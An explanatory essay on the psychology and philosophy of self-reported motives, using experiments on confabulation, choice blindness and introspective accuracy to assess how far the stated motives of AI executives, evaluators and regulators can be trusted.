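# How reliable people are about their own motives, and how far to trust those who build and oversee AI

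## What it means to report one's own motives, and why AI oversight relies on it

People often explain their decisions by describing their motives, and others often use those descriptions to decide whether to trust them. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for well over a century about how accurate such descriptions are. The question now has practical importance in artificial intelligence (AI), because a few companies build the most powerful systems and the people who run them commonly cite their own values as a reason for confidence.

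On 25 May 2026, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the Vatican presentation of *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical (a formal papal letter) on AI. In *Address by Christopher Olah* (Olah, 2026), he said that every frontier lab, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He named the pressure to stay commercially viable and at the front of research, geopolitical pressure, and pride and ambition. He said these will always influence the people in the labs, however sincerely they intend to do right, so he asked for outside critics, "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

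In the same speech, Olah said he had gone into AI because he wanted the technology to turn out well for humanity. Even if he is entirely sincere, the incentives still act on him by his own account, so his sincerity cannot show that they have not affected his company's decisions. Yet it would be strange to treat the statement as worthless. How much weight should someone give a sincere statement of good motives when deciding whether to rely on it?

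A motive is a desire or interest that helped to produce a decision, whether or not the person knows it. A self-report is what a person says about their own thoughts, reasons, motives or values. By these definitions, a self-report about a motive may not match the motive.

### Four things a person may report

The head of an AI company might approve the release of a new model and then answer questions about it. She says that she believes the model is safe, that she considered the results of the safety tests, and that those results, not a rival's launch the week before, led her to approve the release. She also says that she would hold back a dangerous model even if her company were far ahead of everyone else and answered to nobody. All four statements are self-reports, but she has a quite different relation to the facts behind each one.

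She can know her present belief by introspection, which means finding out about one's own mental states from the inside rather than by watching one's behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three minimum conditions: the process must yield judgements about mental states, about one's own mind only, and about the present or the moment just past. Someone who discovers that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has not introspected. Philosophers dispute whether such knowledge is ever infallible, but even Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, the psychologists best known for doubting that people can perceive the causes of their own conduct, allowed "near certainty" about present attitudes and sensations. Outsiders also have no accepted measure of attitudes that would overrule what she says. She can still be wrong about the model's safety, even if she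 knows that she believes it is safe.

Minutes or emails may help to show whether she considered the test results, but a person can consider a good reason without acting on it. Philosophers separate the reasons that favour an action from the reasons that motivate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but a corrupt minister might introduce it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Similarly, someone may see two reasons to vacuum the house early, that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and act on only one of them.

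To say that the tests led her to approve the release is therefore a stronger claim than to say that she considered them, because it is a claim about what caused her decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no major philosopher now holds that people have infallible knowledge of the causes of their decisions, and on one reading of the evidence people cannot discover these causes by introspection at all.

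Olah reportedly considered withdrawing Anthropic from the launch of the pope's encyclical after reading its position on AI, according to The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026). Hale (2026), in *NYT*, a newsletter post about the New York Times story behind that report, says the reason was the encyclical's stance on machine consciousness. As a scientist who studies the inside of these models, Olah might have objected because he thought the passage was mistaken, and as a co-founder, because it was awkward for the company. He could have had both motives, and it is not obvious that he could say how much each one mattered.

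The executive cannot know by introspection what she would do with more power or a different stake. A voter can know how she feels about an election today, but she cannot know by introspection alone that she will feel depressed if her candidate loses in November. The executive can likewise report that she now intends to hold back a dangerous model. Whether she would keep to that intention through a year in which it lost the company its lead depends on circumstances she has not yet faced. It also depends on her character, and philosophers of mind generally do not count character traits as something people can directly introspect.

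Evidence about one kind of self-report may not apply to another. People can report quite well on some simple mental processes, such as where their attention went during a visual search. But Sackur's survey of the field, *Introspection* (2026), treats as unsettled whether that ability is on a continuum with broader self-knowledge. Accuracy on simple tasks is therefore weak support for someone's account of why they released a product.

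### Impartiality

When AI developers and overseers ask to be trusted, they are often claiming to be impartial. Developers are the companies that build powerful AI systems and the people who make decisions within them. An overseer is anyone whose job is to judge or restrain an AI system or its developer, including board members, safety staff, outside evaluators and regulators.

A person is impartial when they reach the judgement they would have reached if their own stake had been different or absent. Philosophers also define impartiality by what must not affect a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) builds on a definition by Bernard Gert, for whom a person is impartial in some respect, towards some group, if what they do in that respect does not depend at all on which members of the group gain or lose. Cullity's *Impartiality* (2013) requires only that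 the deliberator's own interests have no *undue* influence. This standard is easier to meet, but it leaves room for argument about how much influence is due, which an interested party will tend to judge in their own favour.

By Gert's definition, the claim "I am impartial" is incomplete unless the speaker adds towards whom and in what respect. A professor on a hiring committee may be impartial between the candidates, and impartial between her children in the care she gives them, while rightly preferring her children to everyone else's. The head of an AI company may be impartial between two customers but not between her company and a competitor. Impartiality also differs from good judgement. An umpire who calls pitches erratically, without regard to which team benefits, is a bad umpire but still impartial between the teams, and a safety evaluator who passes every model without examining it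 is impartial in the same way.

The definition also shows why impartiality is so hard to observe from within. Write J(*e*, *s*) for the judgement that a person reaches on evidence *e* when they have stake *s*. They are impartial with respect to that stake if

J(*e*, *s*) = J(*e*, *s*′)

for the other stakes *s*′ that they might have had, including none. In any real decision the person has one stake and reaches one judgement, so they only ever see the left-hand side. A present thought is there to be noticed. The judgement that the executive would have reached as an employee of a rival, or as a regulator with no shares, never took place, and no amount of attention to her own mind will turn it up.

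She can try to imagine it. Adam Smith recommended something like this in 1759, when he advised people in a conflict of interests to look at it through the eyes of a third person with no connection to either side. The exercise may well be useful, but it gives her a prediction about herself, made while she still has the stake whose influence is in doubt. Paying close attention to her reasoning has the same limit. If the stake made the reassuring test results look a little stronger than they were, she would find strong test results when she looked inward.

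Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, takes a more radical view in *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*. He argues that introspection is necessarily an unreliable way to tell whether one is biased, and that this doesn't depend on contingent facts about human psychology. He also argues that a person's social environment can make them biased even when their own thinking works impeccably, in which case they would find no fault by looking inward. Kelly grants that many people find these claims deeply counterintuitive. Even if one rejects both, the right-hand side of the equation is still missing.

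Financial regulators have dealt with the problem by judging auditors' independence from an outsider's point of view. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, describe the standard that the US Securities and Exchange Commission released in 2000. Under it, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor cannot judge impartially, even if the auditor feels impartial. But Moore and colleagues caution that the profession has tended to answer crises with changes that improve the appearance of independence and leave the conflict of interest in place.

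### Three ways a report can be false

A man tells the buyer of his car that he is selling it because he is moving abroad. His real reason is that the gearbox is failing. This is a lie because he knows his real motive and states a different one.

Self-deception is holding a false belief, about oneself or the world, because it is convenient. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, gives the example of a businesswoman whose firm shows signs of failing. She maintains that things are picking up, and even takes out a loan. If asked why she borrowed, she may well say sincerely that the firm is about to grow. She has the information that would correct her. Philosophers disagree about whether someone like her must intend to deceive herself. Alfred Mele's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), requires no such intention. It is enough, roughly, that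 her wishes bias how she handles the evidence, that this produces the false belief, and that the evidence she has counts against it.

People can also misreport a motive simply because they don't know it. A woman in a restaurant orders the fish and says she felt like fish. Her friends have noticed that she nearly always orders whatever the first person at the table orders, out of a mild wish to fit in. The truth would not embarrass her much, and she gains nothing by missing it. She has just never noticed the habit, so when someone asks about her choice, she confabulates, meaning that she sincerely gives a false explanation.

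People who report their motives sincerely are not lying, but they can still be wrong. That is why Olah could vouch for the good intentions of many people in the labs and still say that the incentives influence them.

The remedies differ too. Penalties can deter the car seller because he knows what he is hiding and can weigh the gain against the penalty. In the standard economic model, which goes back to Gary Becker in 1968, the deterrent is roughly the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. Feldman (2017), in *Using behavioral ethics to curb corruption*, objects that people who do not think of their conduct as corrupt are unlikely to make this calculation, so a larger fine does not deter them. He would put the money into detection instead.

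The businesswoman at least already has the evidence. Someone who does not share her wish can go through the accounts with her or make the decision about the loan in her place. An explicit reminder may also help. Feldman describes an experiment he ran with Eliran Halali in which workers at a survey firm reviewed a research institution. Those who heard that it might later hire them wrote more favourable reviews. Explicitly telling participants beforehand which actions were legal and moral was effective against this bias, but a word-completion exercise on moral themes was not. A single experiment with a small stake can hardly show that a reminder would work against the influence of years of salary and loyalty.

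A fine or an appeal to conscience won't help the woman in the restaurant, because she is already being honest. A record of her past orders might help, and so might ordering before she hears what anyone else is having. Ordering first is a simple form of blinding, which means keeping from a judge information that could bias the judgement. Blinding also works without anyone needing to know which kind of falsehood they are dealing with. An expert who does not know who is paying for an opinion cannot slant it towards the payer, whether from dishonesty, self-deception or ignorance.

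That matters because outsiders usually cannot tell the three apart. Moore and colleagues think most professionals are unaware of how the pressures on them build up, so it is too harsh to assume that they always realise when they are giving way to a conflict of interest. They infer this from research on motivated reasoning and from auditors' incentives, not from a count of cases, so "most" is a judgement. But if this is even roughly right, a developer that answers doubts about its decisions by pointing to the honesty of its staff has addressed only the possibility of lying, not the other two.

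### Where AI decisions lean on such reports

Release decisions are the clearest example. Tests inform them, but someone still has to judge how much remaining risk is acceptable, and that person often gains from a launch. When the company says that safety came first, it is making a claim about what caused its decision.

People hold very different values, and developers must favour some over others when they train a model, so their choice depends on a claim of impartiality. Olah said that the character of these systems is more a matter for the humanities, religion, philosophy and society at large than for computer science. PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) reports that executives are seeking input from leaders of various faiths. This consultation exposes companies to more views, but if a company decides whom to ask and what to adopt, outsiders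 still have to take its word that it chose fairly.

A company that promises, for instance, to stop work if a model proves dangerous is predicting how it will act when it may have much more at stake than it does now. Governance arrangements such as independent boards can help hold the company to its promise, provided their members do not come to share that stake.

Outside evaluators vouch for their own independence. Accounting firms did the same while the managers whose books they checked hired and paid them. Moore and colleagues conclude that personal testimonials of auditor independence deserve scepticism. An AI evaluator that relies on a developer for money or access to its models is in a similar position.

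Officials claim to act for the public, but it may be impossible to tell from an act alone whether they did. Feldman points out that a vote for a regulation, or the promotion of an employee, can be entirely proper on its face and corrupt only because of its motive. In his example, an official promotes a capable employee whose uncle gave money to the official's campaign. The official may rate the employee more highly than the work deserves and never realise why. A regulator who has the prospect of a job in the AI industry could make the same mistake just as innocently when clearing an AI system for public use.

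## Which facts about their own decisions people can report

A regulator who honestly explains why she cleared an AI system may still be wrong about her reasons, so it helps to ask whether she could know them before asking whether she is being honest. Psychologists have studied how well people know what influenced their choices by establishing the influences, either through an experiment or from a long run of choices, and comparing them with the person's own account.

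### The stockings on the table

The sceptical case owes most to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which argues that people are aware of the results of their thinking but have little or no direct access to the processes behind them. Someone asked for their mother's maiden name usually has the answer at once and cannot say how it came to mind. Nisbett and Wilson thought that judgements and choices work in much the same way, except that people rarely admit they don't know how they reached them. When asked why they took a job or like a colleague, they answer fluently.

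If people don't observe the process, their answers must come from somewhere else. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people work out which causes would be plausible, mostly using ideas common in their culture. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. He may well be right, but a stranger could have reached the same answer by the same reasoning.

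Their most famous evidence came from a mock consumer survey. Interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually "with a worried glance at the interviewer". Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after failing to sway shoppers with the smell of the garments.

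In another of their experiments, people reversed cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They denied that disliking him had affected their ratings, and said that these traits had made them dislike him.

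Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in these studies. They had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, though they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. Some shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. And people who missed a real influence may often have named a more important one instead.

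### Comparing a person with an outsider

People can explain their own decisions correctly by guessing, so a correct explanation doesn't show that they looked inward successfully. Nisbett and Wilson therefore compared people's explanations with the guesses of outsiders. If outsiders who know only the basic facts of the situation do just as well, we need not assume that the people used any private knowledge.

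Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the clearest version of this test. Women read a long file on a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The participants rated how much they liked her and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible she was. They then said how each detail had affected each rating. Outsiders who never saw the file answered the same questions from one-line descriptions of the details.

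The researchers calculated the real effects by comparing the ratings of people who had read different versions. For intelligence, the participants' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with those effects. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear match, and 0 means no linear relation.) For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, so the reports were close to useless. The outsiders' guesses resembled the participants' reports on all four ratings, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99, and were just as accurate about intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had relied on the same common ideas about what affects such judgements, ideas that happened to be accurate for intelligence but poor for the other three ratings.

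People whose profession has written rules may describe their decisions accurately because they know the rules. Nisbett and Wilson expected university admissions officers to report the weight they give to grades fairly accurately, because they have learned what weight they are supposed to give. They suggested checking whether a stockbroker's account of how he makes judgements predicts those judgements any better than his account of how another stockbroker makes them. An AI safety evaluator who says she gave most weight to tests for dangerous capabilities may be right, but if that is also her organisation's policy, she could be reciting it.

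Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their thesis in a form no evidence could refute. The worry is understandable, because Nisbett and Wilson took wrong reports as signs that people lack access to their mental processes, and attributed correct ones to a lucky choice of theory. Smith and Miller also argued that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests, and that the data from Nisbett and Bellows, properly analysed, give clear evidence that people do have access. They recommended that researchers ask under what conditions people have access, rather than whether they have it.

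The comparison with outsiders at least makes the thesis testable, since people with private knowledge should be more accurate than outsiders. Newell and Shanks (2014) report in their critical review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, that later experiments have clearly shown that they sometimes are more accurate.

### What the shoppers got wrong

Newell and Shanks also doubt that the shoppers were mistaken, an argument they credit to Smith and Miller. Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair unless it is worse than the last. Because the pairs are identical, she ends up with the right-most one. She compared quality throughout, so she is correct to give quality as her reason and to deny that she chose by position. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the one seen on Thursday. It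 would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that person's choice.

The shoppers generally examined the stockings from left to right, but nobody asked whether they were comparing each pair with the one before. The explanation is plausible but untested, so the experiment cannot show that the shoppers were unaware of how they chose.

*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, December 2025) makes a related criticism, arguing that sceptics have made two mistakes about the stocking study. The first is to expect people to introspect the causes of a decision process rather than the process itself. The second is to confuse introspection with other activities, such as reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. A shopper who answers an interviewer's question after choosing may be doing either of these, in which case her mistakes would be weak evidence about introspection.

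These replies make the study much weaker evidence that people don't know their own thinking, but they are less useful for deciding whether to trust a regulator. If the interviewers had reversed the stockings, or led the shopper along the table from the other end, she would probably have preferred a different pair, and she didn't know that. In the same way, a regulator who hopes for a job in the AI industry might read an ambiguous test result as reassuring and clear the system because of it. Her account of her reasoning would be accurate, but her impartiality would still be in doubt. Asking about her motives means asking about causes, usually some time after the decision. *Telling Just What We Know* defends a view on which neither finding those causes nor looking back on the decision counts as introspection, so a defence of introspection based on that view does not cover her answer.

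### Reports of what a person noticed

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) gave the most detailed early account of when people can report accurately on their own thinking. In their theory, short-term memory holds the small amount of information a person is attending to at any moment. People can report this information while they have it in mind, and often just afterwards. If a researcher asks about something they never attended to, they have to infer the answer, and they are frequently wrong.

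The theory does well on simple tasks. In one experiment, people sorted cards while stating the rule they were following. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, people gave reasons for where they had placed each card, and the reasons fitted the placements on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. These people were consciously applying a rule and had to state it within moments, so the results show how accurate self-reports can be under nearly ideal conditions.

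Ericsson and Simon thought that Nisbett and Wilson had mostly relied on studies with far worse conditions. In one, men took a placebo that they believed would cause palpitations and trembling, and then accepted much stronger electric shocks than other participants, presumably because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. The experimenter asked each man why he had taken more shock than average. A typical answer was that he had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. Ericsson and Simon point out that it isn't clear he was being asked to remember anything. The men had not compared themselves with the other group while taking the shocks, so they had no memory of a comparison to report.

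They also blamed delay, but this is less convincing because Nisbett and Wilson asked most of their questions within minutes or even seconds of the decision. The form of the question probably did more harm than the delay.

Ericsson and Simon defend people's reports of what they were thinking about, but are much less encouraging about reports of motives. They write that when researchers ask people for their motives and reasons, the information may not be directly available, or available at all, in many ordinary activities. People asked how they would have acted in different circumstances cannot answer from memory, because the event did not happen. They also found that people report less about a process once practice has made it automatic. An evaluator may be able to describe her reasoning for her first review of an AI model in more detail than for her hundredth.

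Their work also suggests that reports are more informative when they include specific details. If someone who has solved a problem merely agrees that she broke it into smaller steps, she could be guessing, since most people solve problems that way. If she immediately names particular steps, and they fit the other evidence of how she solved it, her answer is much harder to explain unless she remembers them. An interviewer could likewise ask an executive which test results she looked at before approving a release, and what she thought when she read them. What she leaves out is weaker evidence than what she reports. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone's spoken thoughts is relatively reliable only for what it contains.

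Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they are currently sensing and a great deal about their own past, and that they know their emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. Ericsson and Simon, on the other side of the debate, noted that their own theory predicts people can report exactly these things.

### Comparing reported weights with fitted weights

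Most important decisions involve weighing several considerations. To test how accurately people can report the weights they use, researchers have long asked them to judge many cases, calculated from the judgements how much each consideration counted, and compared the results with what people say. The early findings were discouraging. When 13 professional stockbrokers rated stocks, the weights they reported correlated only 0.34 with the weights calculated from their ratings. People in such studies tended to overstate the importance of minor considerations and understate that of major ones.

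Newell and Shanks suspect that the method was partly to blame, because researchers typically asked for the weights only once, after a long series of judgements. Some people may have described how important a consideration is in general rather than how much they had used it. A recognition test gave better results. Doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs such as cholesterol-lowering medicines to 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 charts of weights, one of them calculated from their own decisions, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own approach. 48 percent of the doctors included their own chart, against 25 percent expected by chance, so they had some knowledge of their own weights, though it was limited.

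Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, identified a further problem with the older studies, which assumed that everyone decides by weighing all the considerations and adding them up. Many people take shortcuts, and a researcher who fits the wrong kind of equation to their choices will underestimate how well those people know themselves.

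Morris and colleagues therefore allowed for shortcuts. In five studies with 1,144 people in the United States, some participants made choices and others tried to work out how they had chosen. Each chooser made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films. A table described both options on nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, the choosers rated how much they had cared about each attribute and answered questions about how they had decided.

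In the fullest method of choosing, a person gives each option a value

V = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

and takes the option with the higher value. Each *x* is the option's score on one attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the weight that the person gives to that attribute. Suppose that someone cares only about size, with a weight of 0.75, and the kitchen, with a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.415. Home B scores 0.3 and 0.9, so its value is 0.405, and the person narrowly prefers A. Had the weight on the kitchen been 0.30, B would have won. One choice reveals little, but a hundred of them narrow down the weights considerably.

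The researchers also considered three shortcuts. A person might decide on a single attribute, treat every attribute that matters as equally important, or note which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. Counting the permitted combinations, there were six possible methods. Only 40 percent of participants used the full method, which supports the suspicion that older studies had misjudged many people.

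| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who named their full method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, so they could score a perfect correlation just by naming it. The others did nearly as well, as the second row shows. By guessing, about one person in six would have named the right method. More than that did, so people also knew something about their method, though most got at least part of it wrong.

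The film results are probably the better guide to decisions that matter. Far fewer people relied on a single attribute, and participants had a small stake in choosing well because they had to watch a trailer for one of the films they chose. A correlation of 0.57 means that the reported weights account for about a third of the variation in the fitted weights.

The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to forecast the results for homes. On average they predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average of 0.32. The experts were so sceptical of self-knowledge that their forecast was too low even for films. But they were almost exactly right about method, predicting that 36 percent of people would report it correctly.

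### Observers who saw every choice

Morris and colleagues then repeated the comparison with outside observers, who each saw all of one person's choices and tried to report that person's weights and method. The observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, even though only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy. The average correlation between their reported weights and the fitted weights was lower by 0.17 for homes and by 0.25 for films, and they were also less likely to name the full method correctly.

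The choosers therefore knew something that a motivated observer could not get from their choices. Introspection is the obvious explanation, but they could also have remembered similar choices from their own lives, or had theories about their own tastes. Morris and colleagues think such memories and theories are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age, race and other demographics. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence doesn't rule the alternatives out.

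The result contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's broad claim that people explain themselves no better than observers can, but it does not contradict the stocking study. Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that people would never think to mention, such as an item's position on a table, whereas Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that people saw 100 times. A person could report the relative importance of size and traffic almost perfectly without knowing that she favours whichever home she sees last.

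### From renting homes to overseeing AI

Accurate self-report was easier in the experiment than it is for most decisions about AI. The researchers told participants at the outset to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would be questioned about it later. A board member in a meeting about a release is more likely to be thinking about the release than about how they are making the decision. Participants also reported on their choices soon after making them, whereas an executive may have to explain a decision months later.

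The table of attributes also helped participants a great deal. It listed what they might be weighing, and Morris and colleagues think that influences may be harder to notice when nobody has set them out. An executive deciding on a release gets no table that lists the effect on her shares beside the results of safety tests. The table also gave the score for every attribute, so participants only had to know their weights. In a release decision, someone has to judge how reassuring the test results are. If the executive's shares make the results look better to her, they have changed one of the *x*s in the equation, and she could report all of her weights correctly without noticing the shares' influence.

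Finally, nobody had a reason to hide a motive from themselves, because it is not embarrassing to care more about a kitchen than about traffic. Morris and colleagues warn that people choosing between other people may prefer not to know about their own social biases, or may know and not want to say. An executive would find it much more uncomfortable to discover that she released a model early to beat a rival, so it would be a mistake to apply the figure of 0.80, or even 0.57, to her account of why she released it early.

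Accuracy varied widely around the average, from near perfect for some people to worse than chance for others. The researchers tested many possible predictors of accuracy, including attention, reasoning ability, experience and people's own ratings of how reflective and insightful they are, but none reliably predicted it. Some of the variation may be noise, since each person's correlation rests on only nine attributes, and noise would make real predictors harder to find. Still, they found no evidence that people who think they know themselves well are any better at explaining their choices. If a founder says that she has examined her motives carefully and is unusually self-aware, a listener has little reason to trust her account more than anyone else's.

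Someone with a long enough record of an overseer's decisions on similar cases could fit weights to those decisions in the same way. They could then check the overseer's account against the weights, without relying on how insightful the overseer feels.

### How far to accept different claims

The evidence supports some self-reports much better than others. The claims below all come from the executive who approved a release. Assuming she is being honest, they range from claims a listener can largely accept to claims that introspection can hardly support.

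1. "I think this model is safe, and I intend to withdraw it if that changes." These are a present belief and a present intention, and she is the best available source on both.

2. "I read the cyberattack results the night before, and one of them worried me." This is a specific memory of something she noticed. It deserves a good deal of trust, particularly if she made a note at the time. If she doesn't mention another result, she may still have seen it.

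3. "In this year's approvals, I have given more weight to test results than to the schedule." This resembles what participants told Morris and colleagues, provided that she thought about both considerations each time. It is useful evidence, but she has more reason than they did to prefer one answer.

4. "I weighed everything together before deciding." She may have done, but fewer than half of the participants in any of the studies could fully describe how they had combined a mere nine attributes. She may also have given some of the considerations she lists almost no weight.

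5. "I approved last spring's release because of the tests." This is a causal claim about a single past decision, and it is also what anyone familiar with the company's policy would have guessed. She could be remembering or reconstructing, and may not be able to tell which. In experiments on choice blindness, people even give reasons for choices that they did not make.

6. "My shares made no difference, and I would have decided the same without them." To know this by introspection, she would need access to a decision that she never made. The shoppers were just as sure about the position of the stockings.

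## What the reasons people give are worth

When an executive says she approved a release because of the safety tests, her listeners probably judge the explanation partly by how it sounds. A prompt, detailed and apparently sincere answer seems more likely to be true than a vague one. Researchers can test this by finding or creating situations in which they know someone's explanation is wrong, and checking whether it sounds different from a correct one.

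### Explanations from patients

Some of the most striking cases come from people with severe epilepsy whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. After this operation, a picture flashed on one side of a screen reaches only the opposite hemisphere. The left hemisphere controls the right hand and, in most people, speech.

In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S. He looked at the middle of a screen while they flashed a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. They laid out several pictures and asked him to point to those that went with what he had seen. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand, which matched the claw, and to a shovel with his left, which matched the snow. When they asked him why, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken, and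 that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

He was wrong about why he had picked the shovel. The hemisphere that controlled his speech had never received the picture of snow, so he could talk only about the claw and what he saw his left hand doing. He confabulated a sensible explanation from these and stated it as fact rather than as a guess.

Some people whose left side is paralysed after a right-hemisphere stroke insist that they can move normally. If a doctor asks such a patient to raise her left arm, she may say she is tired, that her arthritis is bad today, or that she has just raised it. The denial often fades over days or weeks.

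These cases prove that people can explain their own behaviour fluently and sincerely without any access to its cause, but they don't show how often healthy people do so. P.S. confabulated about information that surgery had cut off from his speech, whereas a healthy person's hemispheres exchange information all the time. Many stroke patients with the same paralysis know they are paralysed, so those who deny it have probably also lost some ability to check their beliefs, which healthy people still have. A healthy person is in P.S.'s position only when, for some other reason, they never noticed the real cause of a decision, as probably happened to the shoppers in the stocking study.

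### Interpreting oneself

Several theorists think P.S. was doing what everyone does, but with worse information. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in 1972 that people often learn their own attitudes by observing what they do, especially when their inner feelings are weak or unclear. A man asked whether he likes brown bread might reply that he must, since he is always eating it. Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that builds explanations of a person's actions and feelings from whatever information reaches it.

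The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who has developed the idea furthest, argues that people understand their own judgements and decisions with the same mental faculty they use to understand other people's. In his view, they usually know themselves better than they know anyone else because they have much more evidence, including inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings. But they still have to interpret that evidence, and they do it so quickly that they don't notice and believe they are observing their thoughts directly.

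Carruthers's opponents, including the philosophers Alvin Goldman, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, believe that people also have a more direct way of detecting their own mental states. They accept that people sometimes interpret themselves, particularly when explaining why they did something, but deny that errors in those explanations show that people have no other method. They can also point to people who say they sometimes have a definite thought with no words, images or feelings attached, which would leave nothing to interpret. Carruthers can reply that such reports are themselves interpretations, and it is hard to see what experiment would settle the matter.

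Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, used brain scans to show that people explaining choices they had not made used a brain network that also serves to understand other people. This fits Carruthers's theory, but an opponent can accept it too, because these people had already lost track of their choice and had little option but to interpret. Morris and colleagues found that people report their own weights better than observers who saw every choice. That counts only against the most extreme version of self-interpretation, in which people have no better evidence than a bystander.

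Someone deciding whether to believe the executive does not need to settle this dispute, because both sides accept that people often construct their explanations of why they acted and that these explanations can be wrong.

### Swapped faces

To study confabulation in healthy people, researchers needed to be sure that an explanation was false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a technique from stage magic. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and participants pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then slid one photograph across the table and asked them to pick it up and explain their choice. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card hidden behind the chosen photograph to give participants the face they had turned down.

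The study's 120 participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time. Including what they said in interviews afterwards raised the total to no more than 26 percent. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to notice than swaps between similar ones. Participants noticed more when they could look for as long as they liked, but still missed most of the swaps. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. The term refers to accepting an outcome one did not choose and, often, justifying it as if one had.

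Some of the reasons could only have been about the swapped face, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said he liked her dark hair. A few fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photograph was not smiling. Independent raters, who did not know which reasons followed a swap, scored them all for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between reasons for real choices and reasons for swapped ones. However, the reasons averaged fewer than 40 characters, and longer ones might have revealed a difference.

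Participants also overestimated their ability to notice a swap. After the experiment, Johansson and colleagues described a study with swapped faces to those who had voiced no suspicion, and asked whether they would notice such a swap. Of the people who had just missed all three swaps, 84 percent said they would.

Specific details are usually a good sign that someone remembers a decision, as Ericsson and Simon's work suggests, but people can also get details from what is in front of them. The participants could describe the swapped face in detail because they were holding the photo. Similarly, an executive with the test report open can quote exact figures whether or not they influenced her. A detail is stronger evidence if she could only know it from memory, such as which result she first misread and who corrected her.

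### Swapped opinions

Few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive, so the same group of researchers moved on to moral and political opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements. Some people rated general principles and others rated current controversies, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to combat crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper carrying some of the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing altered versions underneath. The changes, such as replacing "forbidden" with "permitted", meant that participants' ratings of those statements now expressed the opposite of what they had meant.

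The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. Three raters who did not know the participants' original views judged that 53 percent of them argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants who had chosen the end of the scale still missed about a third of the reversals. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no more likely than others to notice the reversals.

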